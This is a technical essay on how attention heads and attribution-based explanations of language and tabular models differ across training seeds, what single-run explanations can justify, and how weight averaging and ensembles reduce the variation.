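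The residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output, varied less between seeds than the attention heads did. Bali and colleagues compared it using centered kernel alignment, which measures whether two models represent the same inputs as similar to each other, even if their internal coordinates are rotated. They compared attention tables using cosine similarity. The two scores are on different scales, so the size of the difference means little. Still, the result fits the fact that the runs produce similar outputs, since the outputs of different heads can add up to a similar total.

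### What would unrelated heads score?

A stability of 0.70 is hard to judge without knowing how similar unrelated heads would be, and the paper gives no such baseline. It would not be zero. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row is the same for every head. Three idealized heads show how much such overlap matters. One always attends to the previous token, one always attends to the first token, and one spreads its attention evenly over all the available tokens. (For the first token, all three attend to the token itself.)

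| Heads compared | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token and first token | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Even attention and previous token | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Even attention and even attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For a text of n tokens, the first row of the table is 2/n, because the two heads agree only on the first two tokens. The second row is √(Hₙ/n), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

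The team asked for prompts of 15 to 80 tokens, so 0.70 is far above the similarity of two heads that focus sharply on different tokens. But two heads with broad attention could reach 0.70 without having much in common. Choosing the best of 8 or 16 candidates also raises the score. Even the perfect 1.0 in layer 1 may partly reflect simple patterns that many heads share.

The paper's closest thing to a baseline compares heads within the same layer of one model. Heads resembled one another most in the early and late layers and least in the middle, and stability followed the same pattern. A good match is easy to find in a layer full of similar heads. A fairer test would compare a head's best match in another run with the most similar other head in its own layer. If the match in the other run is no closer, that run has no specific counterpart to the head.

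Bali and colleagues also cut 20 texts to lengths between 5 and 50 words and found that stability fell sharply as the texts got longer. They attribute this to the more varied interactions between tokens in longer texts. But the table shows that similarity can fall with length even when the heads' behavior doesn't change, so some of the drop may come from the similarity measure.

### Weight decay makes heads more alike

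Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to have less stable heads. The correlation was negative in 25 of the 26 architectures. The eight two-layer architectures provide no real evidence, because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. In the other 18, it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96.

This suggested that limiting the growth of the weights might stabilize the heads. The team trained every architecture both with Adam, a standard optimizer, and with AdamW, a version that adds weight decay. AdamW clearly increased stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward layers. It helped little in the 2- and 4-layer models with feed-forward layers. Perplexity was nearly the same with both optimizers.

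For the small models, the Adam and AdamW runs used the same learning rate, so the comparison isolates the effect of weight decay. For GPT-2 small, the AdamW runs also used twice the learning rate of the Adam runs, so weight decay may not be the only cause of the improvement.

Weight decay may well have made the runs more alike, as it did in the earlier two-word model. It might also have raised the similarity score just by making attention more even, since smaller query weights tend to produce smaller differences between attention scores, and heads with even attention look alike whatever they do. Measuring whether AdamW also raises the similarity of unrelated heads would help separate the two effects.

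### Heads that appear on time but in different places

Another approach is to look for heads that do a particular job. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token, which is useful for almost any prediction about text. He scored each head by the average weight that a token gives to the one before it:

R = [ A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1) ] / (n − 1)

where A(i, j) is the weight that token i gives to token j.

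The models belong to the Pythia family of open language models. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released nine additional runs for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. The seed changed both the initial weights and how documents were combined into training sequences, so differences between these runs can't be attributed to the initial weights alone.

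Trott tested the nine seeds at four of the model sizes, using ten English stories. At every size, strong previous-token heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to the highest score in each run explained 95 percent of the variation across all seeds, sizes and checkpoints. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and had higher peak scores.

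The location of the strongest previous-token heads was less regular. In the smallest model, which has six layers, they were in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across the four model sizes, they showed only some tendency to be in the middle layers.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same split for heads that may help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word. For example, "lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" but an animal in "friendly lamb". In the main release of the 14-million-parameter model, one head in layer 3 gave 76 percent of its attention, on average, to the clarifying word (here, "marinated" or "friendly"). Across nine other seeds, attention to that word changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

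This evidence is not fully independent, because both studies used the same nine runs and the clarifying word came directly before the ambiguous one. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the head from the main release attended mostly to "of", so it was largely a previous-token head. A second head in layer 3 still attended to "friendly".

They also tested whether the heads mattered by disabling both. The model's estimates of how closely two uses of a word are related then matched human judgments less well, and the drop was larger than when they disabled two other heads in the same layer. They ran this test only on the main releases, so for the nine seeds there is evidence of similar attention, but not of a similar effect on the model's behavior.

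### A head that one run lacked

Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, compared two copies of a news summarization model with different initial weights. The first had a head that focused on place names. In an article about pests in British cities, for instance, it attended to the locations. The second had no such head, though it had a similar number of heads that attended to neighboring words.

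The two models' summaries had almost the same average score, 38.76 and 38.81, on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. But their ROUGE scores on individual articles differed by an average of eight points. Baan and colleagues suggest that the models' different specializations may explain part of this gap.

The missing head may not explain much. When the team switched off heads one at a time in the first model, ROUGE-1 changed significantly only for a head trained specifically to copy words. A separate pruning method removed 34 of its 64 candidate heads with little loss, while keeping all the heads that attended to neighboring words. So a head can have an easily recognizable specialty and still be dispensable. If such a head barely improves the model, it isn't surprising that one run develops it and another doesn't.

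### Predictions that converge, diverge and converge again

Two runs can have similar heads and still make different predictions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the Pythia runs' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The early peak is probably misleading, because the models seem to give the same wrong default answers at that stage.

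Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used relative entropy to compare the full probabilities that five of the seeds gave to the next token. They found four phases:

| Training steps | Similarity between runs | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | almost unchanged | very little; all tokens are about equally likely |
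| 16 to 256 | rises sharply | how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | falls sharply | how to use the context |
| after 2,000 | rises slowly in larger models | how to use repeated patterns in the context |

The models' predictions improved throughout, even as the runs became less alike. Suppose, for example, that four words could come next and the first is correct. Two untrained runs give each word a probability of 0.25. Later, one run gives them 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05, while the other gives 0.50, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.05. Both have doubled the probability of the correct word, but their relative entropy has risen from 0 to 0.73 nats because they favor different wrong words.

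The previous-token heads emerge during the third phase, when the runs' predictions are diverging. A kind of head can therefore appear at the expected time in every run while the runs learn to use context in different ways. Induction heads form at the start of the fourth phase. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model predict that the same token will follow it again. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilize training, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

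The smallest models never reconverge, and their predictions differ from one another about as much at the end of training as at the start. Larger models reconverge faster. Runs end up with more similar predictions on common words and function words such as "the" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, their predictions differ more at the end of training than at the start.

The result for the largest size may understate how much those runs reconverge. Van der Wal and colleagues identified two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, as outliers with sudden increases in loss and lower accuracy. Seed 3 is one of the five seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues used. No other run in the collection of 50 was an outlier by the same standard, but one outlier can strongly affect an average over five runs.

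### Two solutions to the same bracket puzzle

Blocking particular connections in a model gives stronger evidence of how it works than examining its attention patterns alone. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) did this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using tiny models with two layers and one head per layer, so they didn't need to match heads within a layer.

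The models learned to continue sequences of nested brackets such as "([{}])". To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unclosed bracket. In the standard solution, the head in the second layer gives about 98 percent or more of its attention to that bracket. In tests on harder versions of the task, blocking this connection lowered accuracy on widely separated brackets by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about 1 point.

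One other seed reached comparable accuracy using a different circuit, with its specialized head in the first layer. Sharma and colleagues leave open why. They saw something similar when they trained the same design to match verbs with singular or plural subjects. All four seeds were more than 99 percent accurate. In three of them, blocking the second layer's connection from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also passed some of the information through the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when the team blocked both routes.

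The subject–verb case shows how a circuit found in one run can mislead someone studying another. A researcher who tested only the second layer of the fourth run might wrongly conclude that the model didn't need attention to the subject.

### Depth, and the limits of model size

A head's approximate depth is more consistent across runs than its exact layer. Bali and colleagues placed heads from different architectures on a single map according to their activations, and the heads grouped by relative depth. This is compatible with the Pythia results, since layers 3 and 4 are adjacent in the middle of a six-layer network. In a two-layer model, however, a shift of one layer is half the network's depth.

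A claim such as "a previous-token head forms near the middle after about 2 billion tokens" is therefore more likely to hold for another seed than a claim about "head 2 of layer 3". The evidence for such broader claims is much stronger for heads with simple, widely useful functions than for specialized heads, such as the one for place names.

None of these head comparisons used models larger than 410 million parameters. The largest models with several complete public runs appear to be the 1-billion-parameter models in *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). They include three seeds for each of 25 training datasets, so researchers could repeat the head comparisons at that size without training new models. They would need to check that the runs perform equally well, because with some datasets, accuracy on most tasks had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points across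 the three seeds.

Researchers have also trained larger models with several seeds, but mainly to measure performance. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark scores among eight runs with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the data order stayed the same. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used three seeds at 3 billion parameters and reports that scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points between otherwise identical runs. Another group trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues noted in 2025 that these were not public.

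## What can an explanation of a single run still tell us?

An explanation of a single run can be good evidence about that run, which is all a developer needs when looking for faults in a deployed model. It is much weaker evidence about other runs or about the language in the training texts. It is hardest to use for justifying a decision to the person affected, because another equally accurate run might have led to a different explanation. Some researchers go further and conclude from the differences between seeds that the attribution methods themselves are unreliable.

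### The argument from implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues require attribution methods to give the same scores for networks that compute the same function, a property they call "implementation invariance". They argue that attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the inputs, which does not depend on how the network is built. They also note that if a network has more weights than a function needs, training from different random initializations can end at different weights that compute the same function. They consider it undesirable for the attributions to differ in that case.

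Zafar and colleagues turned this requirement into their comparison of two runs. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. An attribution method should give the same explanation to two models that compute the same function.
2. Two runs that differ only in their seed and agree on most test texts compute the same function.
3. The method gives these two runs different explanations.
4. So the method is unreliable.

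The argument fails at the claim that the two runs compute the same function. Agreement on a test set can't establish this, because two runs can assign the same labels and still respond differently to changes in the text, which is what an explanation measures. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, illustrate this with 200 small networks that differ only in their seed. They kept the best 3 percent, whose accuracies were between 93.3 and 93.6 percent. For some inputs, these networks gave nearly the same probability but had very different gradients. A method that gave them all the same explanation there would misdescribe some of them. Brunet and colleagues therefore note that explanations may vary because they describe each network accurately.

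Requiring only that *nearly* equal functions receive nearly equal explanations doesn't rescue the argument. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients fail that requirement, as the earlier ripple example showed. Exact SHAP scores meet it only for models that are close on every shortened version of a text, and an ordinary test set doesn't contain those versions.

Some methods do violate implementation invariance itself. Consider two ways of computing the same function:

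A = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

B = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

A and B give the same output for every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients scores x₁ at 1.5 and x₂ at −0.5 for both functions. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for A, but 2 and −1 for B, because it processes each layer separately and B subtracts the constant 1 a layer earlier. Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP has the same weakness. Gradients don't have it because the chain rule gives the same result however a function is split into steps.

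The CamemBERT studies used LRP, so some of the variation they found could come from differences in how the runs compute the same result. The criticism may apply only partly, because the studies used a version of LRP adapted to transformers, which gave stable explanations for the "John" and "James" sentences.

### Do equal predictions imply equal reasoning?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, trace arguments of this kind to what they call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it interprets two models differently when they make the same decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg present the assumption as one that other researchers' tests rely on, and leave its validity open.

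The case against single-run explanations depends on the assumption that models with the same predictions reason alike. This is far more doubtful than the converse, that models with the same reasoning process make the same predictions. Bogaert and colleagues cite a survey by Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch for the objection that two different algorithms can reach the same solution. For example, two computer programs can sort every list correctly by entirely different procedures.

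The sorting programs also show that implementation invariance doesn't suit every kind of explanation. An explanation of which inputs determine the output should be the same for both programs, but an explanation of their procedures should differ. Integrated Gradients depends only on the function a model computes, so it can't distinguish two procedures for computing it. Attention weights describe part of the procedure, so they may differ between models that compute the same function.

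Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that a single counterexample is not enough to reject a method. Every explanation simplifies the model and loses information, so a counterexample will always exist. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. There is no settled way to measure this. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models.

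Madhyastha and Jain criticize the models, arguing that the factors behind a decision should be roughly the same whatever the seed. They also ask whether an interpretation applies to one instance of a model or to a whole class of models. Later experiments suggest that the answer depends on the text. An explanation of one run describes nearly all runs when a single name determines the label, but for a typical opinion piece it describes mainly the run it came from.

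Bogaert and colleagues conclude that explaining one run is not enough. If equivalent runs have different explanations, they argue, researchers must at least show that the explanations aren't spread evenly over all the possibilities, because if they were, choosing one would be completely arbitrary. Their results pass this minimal test, since the explanations of both texts correlated above zero across runs, but with a correlation of 0.15, an explanation still depends heavily on the seed.

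Their demand makes more sense for a training procedure than for a finished model. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, make a similar distinction for credit scores. Each applicant has a range of possible scores until the lender picks a model, which fixes the score. Similarly, chance helped determine which words a classifier came to rely on, but the trained classifier does rely on them.

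In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) accept that even faithful explanations depend on which model a training run happens to produce. They propose training every run to use the same library of more than 33,000 concepts and the same representation of a missing word. This would make explanations easier to compare, but they could still disagree because two runs could give the same concept different weights.

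### Finding faults in the deployed model

For debugging, only the deployed model matters. In the newsgroup example, LIME's output suggested that a classifier recognized posts about atheism partly by the word "Posting". If deleting that word changes the classifier's labels, the classifier has that fault even if ten other runs don't.

Developers can test an explanation of a single run on the model itself, using two measures that Jacovi and Goldberg describe. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when the highest-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency is how much of the output remains when only those words are kept. In the earlier two-word model, both measures would confirm that run A relies mainly on "warm", regardless of run B's preference for "funny".

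The case of attention tracing showed that agreement between seeds can't replace this check. Readers' impressions can't replace it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model decides.

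A single run can't show whether a fault comes from the data or the seed, and the remedy depends on which it is. In McCoy's BERT runs, another seed could have helped with swapped subjects and objects, but not with the passive sentences on which every run failed.

The findings also stop applying when the developer retrains the model. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) warns that periodic retraining can make explanations more inconsistent and reduce trust in the decisions. After each retraining, the developer has to look for faults again, including ones that the previous model didn't have.

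### Learning about a language or a field

Scientists also use model explanations to learn about the world, for example in genomics, economics and the search for new materials. *But Are You Sure?* warns that when several models are nearly optimal, explaining one of them may reveal little about the process that produced the data. In a workshop paper of the same name, Marx and colleagues (2022) propose reporting a set of explanations that contains the true model's explanation with high probability.

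A single run gives little support for a general claim. Suppose a researcher finds that one run relies on connectives such as *toutefois* ("however") to recognize opinion. She can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that more than 5 percent of runs would do the same. If she finds the pattern in ten out of ten runs, that figure rises to 74 percent.

Bogaert and colleagues used ten equivalent CamemBERT runs to learn about French journalism. For each run, they averaged each word's LRP scores over 1,000 articles, then kept the words that ranked in the top hundred in at least five runs. For news, these included days of the week and reporting verbs such as *précise* ("specifies"). For opinion, they included *désastre* ("disaster"), *bref* ("in short") and the exclamation mark.

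The team added nine new features based on such patterns to a simple logistic regression model that already had 19. The model's accuracy rose from 88.9 to 89.6 percent on articles from the original source, which was not a significant gain. On articles from another publisher, the newspaper *Le Soir*, it rose significantly, from 76.8 to 80.6 percent. That improvement is stronger evidence than the word scores alone that the patterns reflect something about journalism. The lists also contained likely accidents of the data, such as "parking", and the team didn't test whether a single run would have suggested the same features.

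Even perfect agreement between runs doesn't prove that an explanation is true of the world. In the model of two words that always occur together, weight decay would eventually make all runs agree, but only because it penalizes large weights. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out more generally that such a penalty can select one model even when the observations don't show that it is the right one. More reviews containing both words wouldn't help, and the researcher would need reviews that contain only one of them.

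### Justifying a decision to the person affected

Bogaert and colleagues imagine an automated court that could give a litigant many explanations for its judgment. The explanations look very different to a human reader, but the algorithm provides no way to choose between them. The researchers consider this incompatible with the requirement that a judgment be comprehensible. Giving the litigant just one explanation would be partly arbitrary, even if it sounded convincing. They are less troubled if the explanations form a few groups that match different plausible readings of the law, but it would still be hard to choose one.

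Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a different danger. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that someone will reoffend and an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The judge may then act on a reason that played no part in the prediction. A faithful method would solve this problem but not the one in the automated court, where every explanation could be true of the run it came from.

Brunet and colleagues measured how often explanations of credit and insurance decisions would change. They trained 100 models of the best-performing design with different seeds on each of three datasets and used SHAP to explain the predictions for 1,000 people. Every model received the same sampled inputs, so two models with identical outputs would have identical explanations. For comparison, they took the best 36 of 1,224 models with various designs and settings.

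The table shows how often two explanations of the same person's prediction had different top-three features, and how often they contradicted each other. Two explanations contradicted each other if a feature among the top five in at least one of them raised the predicted risk in one model and lowered it in the other.

| Dataset | Top three differ, seeds only | Contradiction, seeds only | Top three differ, various designs | Contradiction, various designs |
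|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 51% | 9.3% | 79% | 55% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 36% | 10.4% | 60% | 29% |
| Safe Driver (insurance) | 43% | 0.6% | 77% | 24% |

These scores compare each person with a sample of 100 others. When the team compared each person with the average applicant instead, the rates from changing only the seed rose to 48–72 percent for different top-three features and 2.5–20 percent for contradictions.

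Some of the contradictions may be less serious than they sound. A feature ranked fifth can have a small effect, and a slight change may be enough to reverse its sign. The comparison also includes some pairs of models that would have made opposite decisions. But similar predictions did not reliably come with similar explanations. On two of the datasets, how much the predictions varied for a person was practically unrelated to how much the explanations varied.

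The datasets are tables, so the percentages don't carry over to text, but Brunet and colleagues give a reason to expect contradictions there too. They show for linear models that strongly correlated features make contradictions more likely. Take two features on the same scale with correlation ρ, and accept any model whose average squared error is at most ε above the minimum. Without a penalty on the weights, the weight of one feature can then differ from its best value by up to

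√( ε / (1 − ρ²) )

For features with a correlation of 0.99, such as words that nearly always occur together, this range is seven times as wide as for unrelated features.

The seed is also only one of the arbitrary choices behind an explanation. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) studied models that predict whether defendants will fail to appear in court. For many past cases the true answer was unknown, often because the defendant had been in detention. The method used to fill in these missing labels affected the models at least as much as the choice of model type did, and it also changed how the models reached their decisions. A court that compared 100 seeds would miss this source of variation if all the runs used the same labels.

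An explanation of a single run can still tell a person part of what they want to know. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists several things people hope explanations will do, including help them navigate the rules and recognize when to contest a decision. Suppose a model rejects a cover letter mainly because of the word "assisted". The applicant can object that this is a bad reason, and the objection stands even if another run would have rejected the letter because of "temporary". She can also use the explanation to rewrite the letter, but it remains a reliable guide only while the employer keeps using the same run. Brunet and colleagues likewise warn that such explanations may be of little use without a guarantee of how long the model will remain in use.

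What the explanation can't tell her is why the employer used this model rather than an equally accurate one.

### Does anyone have a right to a less arbitrary model?

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that accuracy alone can't justify the choice of a model. It seemed sufficient when people assumed that one model was best. If many models are equally accurate, a rejected applicant can ask why she must accept the one that rejected her. She can ask this even if all the models would have rejected her, since another might have based its decision on something easier for her to change.

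Under United States credit law, as Black and colleagues (2022) describe it, lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. They have to justify how they make decisions only if someone alleges that their method disadvantages a legally protected group. A faithful explanation of a single run may therefore satisfy the duty to give reasons without justifying the choice of model.

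One reply is that nobody is entitled to a particular model. The legal scholar Pauline Kim made this argument to defend employers who choose the least discriminatory of several equally accurate models, even though some people would have done better under another. Black and colleagues respond that if accuracy doesn't entitle anyone to a favorable prediction, people needn't be held to an unfavorable one just because the model is accurate.

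In another reply, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrariness is a problem only when the same algorithm shuts a person out of a whole sector. If every employer used the same model, one unlucky seed could get an applicant rejected by all of them, whereas different models would give her other chances. Black and colleagues object that credit law seems designed to prevent arbitrary decisions even when applicants can turn to another lender.

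Ganesh and colleagues likewise think that the harm depends on what alternatives a person has. They accept some arbitrariness in hiring, where people usually apply to several companies, but consider it a serious concern in law and medicine, where a person often faces a single decision with no equivalent alternative. They illustrate the problem with a borrowed example of a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin. The comparison fits best when equivalent runs produce different outcomes. If all the runs reach the same decision and only their explanations differ, the seed hasn't changed the outcome, but it may have changed the grounds on which a person could appeal.

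Black and colleagues distinguish an arbitrary choice, which nobody has thought about, from a random one that someone has deliberately left to chance, such as a lottery for public housing among equally needy applicants. Developers should first write down and justify what they require of a model besides accuracy, for example similar error rates across groups or reliance on acceptable features. If several models meet these requirements, choosing one by a deliberate random draw can be defensible.

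The public may not accept choosing a run by documented random draw. Ganesh and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found a strong aversion to randomness in automated decisions, even when it is deliberate. A documented draw can justify using one run instead of another, but it doesn't make that run's explanation hold for the others.

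## How can the differences be reduced, and how should the rest be reported?

Fixing the seed makes a run reproducible, but it doesn't make the explanations less arbitrary. A tiny change in the data can also have an effect similar to that of a new seed. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, kept the randomness fixed and left a different training example out for each model. At least two models disagreed on 26 percent of the test cases in a small credit dataset, and on 3 to 6 percent in each of six other datasets. Developers who want steadier explanations therefore have to average over the randomness, within one run or across several, or choose a model with less freedom to vary.

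### Averaging the weights during training

Madhyastha and Jain tried to make a single network depend less on its particular path through training. They adapted stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov and colleagues introduced in 2018. SWA normally averages a network's weights at several points in training, starting once the network is at least 75 percent of the way to convergence. Their version, aggressive stochastic weight averaging (ASWA), averages the weights after every minibatch, starting with the first.

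For each minibatch, ASWA first updates a running average W̄ of the network's weights W:

W̄ ← W̄ + (W − W̄) / (e × n + i + 1)

Here e is the number of completed passes through the data, n is the number of minibatches per pass, and i is the position of the current minibatch, counted from 1. The optimizer then updates W as usual. At the end of each pass, ASWA replaces W with W̄, and the next pass starts from there.

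In an example with one weight and two minibatches per pass, the weight W and its average W̄ both start at 1. The first minibatch leaves W̄ at 1, and the optimizer then moves W to 2. The second raises W̄ to 1 + (2 − 1)/3 = 1.33, and the optimizer then moves W to 2.5. At the end of the pass, W is reset to W̄, which is 1.33.

New weights count for less in the average as training goes on. By the end of the 20th pass, that pass supplies only about 5 percent of the average. This works much like lowering the learning rate, so some of the added stability may come from smaller changes late in training rather than from averaging itself. Comparing this method with ordinary training at a falling learning rate would separate the two effects.

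The norm-filtered version, NASWA, updates the weight average W̄ only after unusually large moves. It keeps a list of "norm differences", which measure how far the weights have moved. If the latest value exceeds the average of the list, NASWA updates W̄ and restarts the list with that value alone. Otherwise it adds the value to the list. If the list contains 0.2 and 0.4, for example, a value of 0.5 triggers an update, but a value of 0.3 right after it does not.

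The table shows average accuracy over ten seeds, in percent, and its standard deviation in percentage points, first for ordinary training and then for ASWA:

| Dataset | CNN accuracy | CNN spread | LSTM accuracy | LSTM spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 89.8 → 90.2 | 0.79 → 0.25 | 89.1 → 90.2 | 1.34 → 0.32 |
| Diabetes | 87.4 → 85.9 | 2.26 → 0.25 | 87.7 → 87.7 | 1.44 → 0.60 |
| SST | 82.0 → 82.5 | 1.01 → 0.39 | 81.9 → 82.0 | 1.11 → 0.60 |
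| Anemia | 90.6 → 91.9 | 0.98 → 0.20 | 91.6 → 91.8 | 0.49 → 0.34 |
| AG News | 95.5 → 96.0 | 0.23 → 0.11 | 95.5 → 96.1 | 0.32 → 0.17 |
| ADR Tweets | 84.6 → 84.4 | 2.65 → 0.54 | 84.7 → 83.8 | 1.79 → 0.45 |

Madhyastha and Jain report that their methods cut the spread by 72 percent on average. That figure matches the CNN results, but for the LSTMs the average cut is smaller, about 55 percent with ASWA and 61 percent with NASWA.

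They also describe the loss of performance as almost zero. This is true on average, since accuracy rises by about 0.2 points over the 12 comparisons, but the CNN loses 1.5 points on Diabetes and the LSTM loses 0.9 points on ADR Tweets. With ten runs each, the Diabetes loss is about twice its standard error and the ADR Tweets loss about one and a half times, so the Diabetes loss is more likely to be real. If the accuracies of ordinary runs are normally distributed, about three quarters of the ordinary CNNs beat the average ASWA network on Diabetes.

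The runs' explanations also became more alike. In one of the paper's examples, both methods lowered the average relative entropy between the runs' attention weights by about 60 percent. The Jaccard distance between the runs' top 20 percent of words also fell, for attention, gradients and LIME. More even attention could explain the drop in relative entropy, but it wouldn't by itself explain the drop in Jaccard distance.

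Averaging weights, as ASWA does, can smooth out the noise of training, but it can't remove the influence of the starting weights in the model with the two words "warm" and "funny". Gradient descent never changes the difference between that model's two weights, so averaging weights from different points in training doesn't change it either. Weight decay can slowly remove this influence, and it also made attention heads more alike in many of the small language models described earlier.

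### Weight averaging in transformers

There appears to be no published test of ASWA on transformer explanations. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021), in *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, come closest, but they used ordinary SWA and compared mistakes instead of explanations. They fine-tuned ALBERT, a relative of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer, on film-review sentences from SST-2, once normally and once with SWA for each of ten seeds. For the SWA runs, they trained normally for two passes over the data, then switched to a constant learning rate and averaged the weights at the end of each further pass.

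SWA raised validation accuracy for seven of the ten seeds. To see whether the runs made the same mistakes, Khurana and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa but can compare more than two runs. They left out one seed whose accuracy was about four points below the others. Across the remaining nine, SWA raised kappa only from 0.39 to 0.41. In their first results, with four seeds, kappa had risen from 0.23 to 0.36, but most of that gain disappeared when they added five more.

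They also tested specific skills with constructed sentences. SWA mostly reduced the number of errors, but the runs still made different ones. On negated positive sentences, kappa was 0.03 without SWA and 0.02 with it, and two seeds became clearly worse at negation. The runs agreed most where they shared a weakness. All of them misjudged sentences that praised a horror film by calling it terrifying.

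ASWA might do better because it averages weights throughout training, but fine-tuning is short. After three passes through the data, about a third of the average would still come from the first pass, when the network has only begun to learn the task. Developers would have to check whether this hurts accuracy.

Making accuracy more stable wouldn't remove the differences in explanations either. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) traces much of the instability in fine-tuning to vanishing gradients, which become too small to train parts of the network properly, and offers a simple training recipe that makes performance significantly more stable. Such a recipe prevents failed runs, but the CamemBERT runs still had very different explanations when their accuracy was nearly identical.

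### Letting several runs vote

An ensemble combines several separately trained models. In the selective ensembles of Black and colleagues, the models vote on a label, and the ensemble abstains if the vote is too close. It counts the votes for the two most popular labels and calculates the probability that fair coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven. If that probability is 5 percent or less, it returns the winning label.

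For each input, the ensemble then has at most a 5 percent chance of returning a label other than the one that most possible runs would choose. The majority label can still be wrong, because most runs may make the same mistake.

The number of runs determines how clear the vote has to be. Five runs are never enough, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of 6.25 percent under the coin rule. Six unanimous runs would pass. The second column of the table follows from the rule when only two labels receive votes, and the others show how often the ensembles abstained in the experiments:

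| Runs in the ensemble | Votes needed | Abstentions, German Credit | Abstentions, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 29% | 3–6% |
| 15 | 12 | 21% | 2–4% |
| 20 | 15 | 17% | 1–4% |

Black and colleagues used datasets of tables and images, mostly from finance and medicine. When they compared single models that differed only in their initial weights, at least two disagreed on 57 percent of the German Credit cases and on 4 to 10 percent of cases in the other datasets. Selective ensembles of ten or more models never gave conflicting labels, though one could answer where another abstained. Abstention rates also differed between groups. With ten models, the German Credit ensembles abstained on 33 percent of younger applicants and 25 percent of older ones.

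A vote among the 100 CamemBERT runs would have ended in abstention on the press excerpt that 57 runs labeled news and 43 labeled opinion, because 100 flips of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven about 19 percent of the time.

The voting guarantee for labels doesn't extend to explanations. Black and colleagues prove that two classifiers can give every input the same label and still have completely different gradients almost everywhere. They start with a classifier that labels an input "yes" when its output is above zero, and with any unrelated function whose values stay within fixed limits. They add a constant to the function where the classifier's label is "yes", lifting it above zero, and subtract one where the label is "no", pushing it below. The shifted function then gives the same labels as the classifier, but it keeps its own gradients except in a narrow strip at the boundary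 between the labels, because adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change a slope.

Stabilizing explanations requires combining the explanations themselves. On German Credit, two single models shared on average only 1.4 of their five most important features. Averaging the gradients of all the models in an ensemble made agreement between ensembles about twice as high as between single models, averaged over the main measures. Abstaining on cases where the models disagree raised agreement further, especially on German Credit, but only because it left those cases out. It didn't make the explanations of the remaining cases any steadier.

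### How many runs does a stable mean need?

The pairwise correlation between runs determines how many of them a stable mean explanation needs. Rescale each explanation as before, so that its scores have variance 1, and suppose that any two runs correlate at r. The average of m runs then has a variance of r + (1 − r)/m. Two such averages, from separate groups of m runs, have a covariance of r, because every run in one group correlates at r with every run in the other. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the two averages:

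r / ( r + (1 − r)/m ) = m × r / ( 1 + (m − 1) × r )

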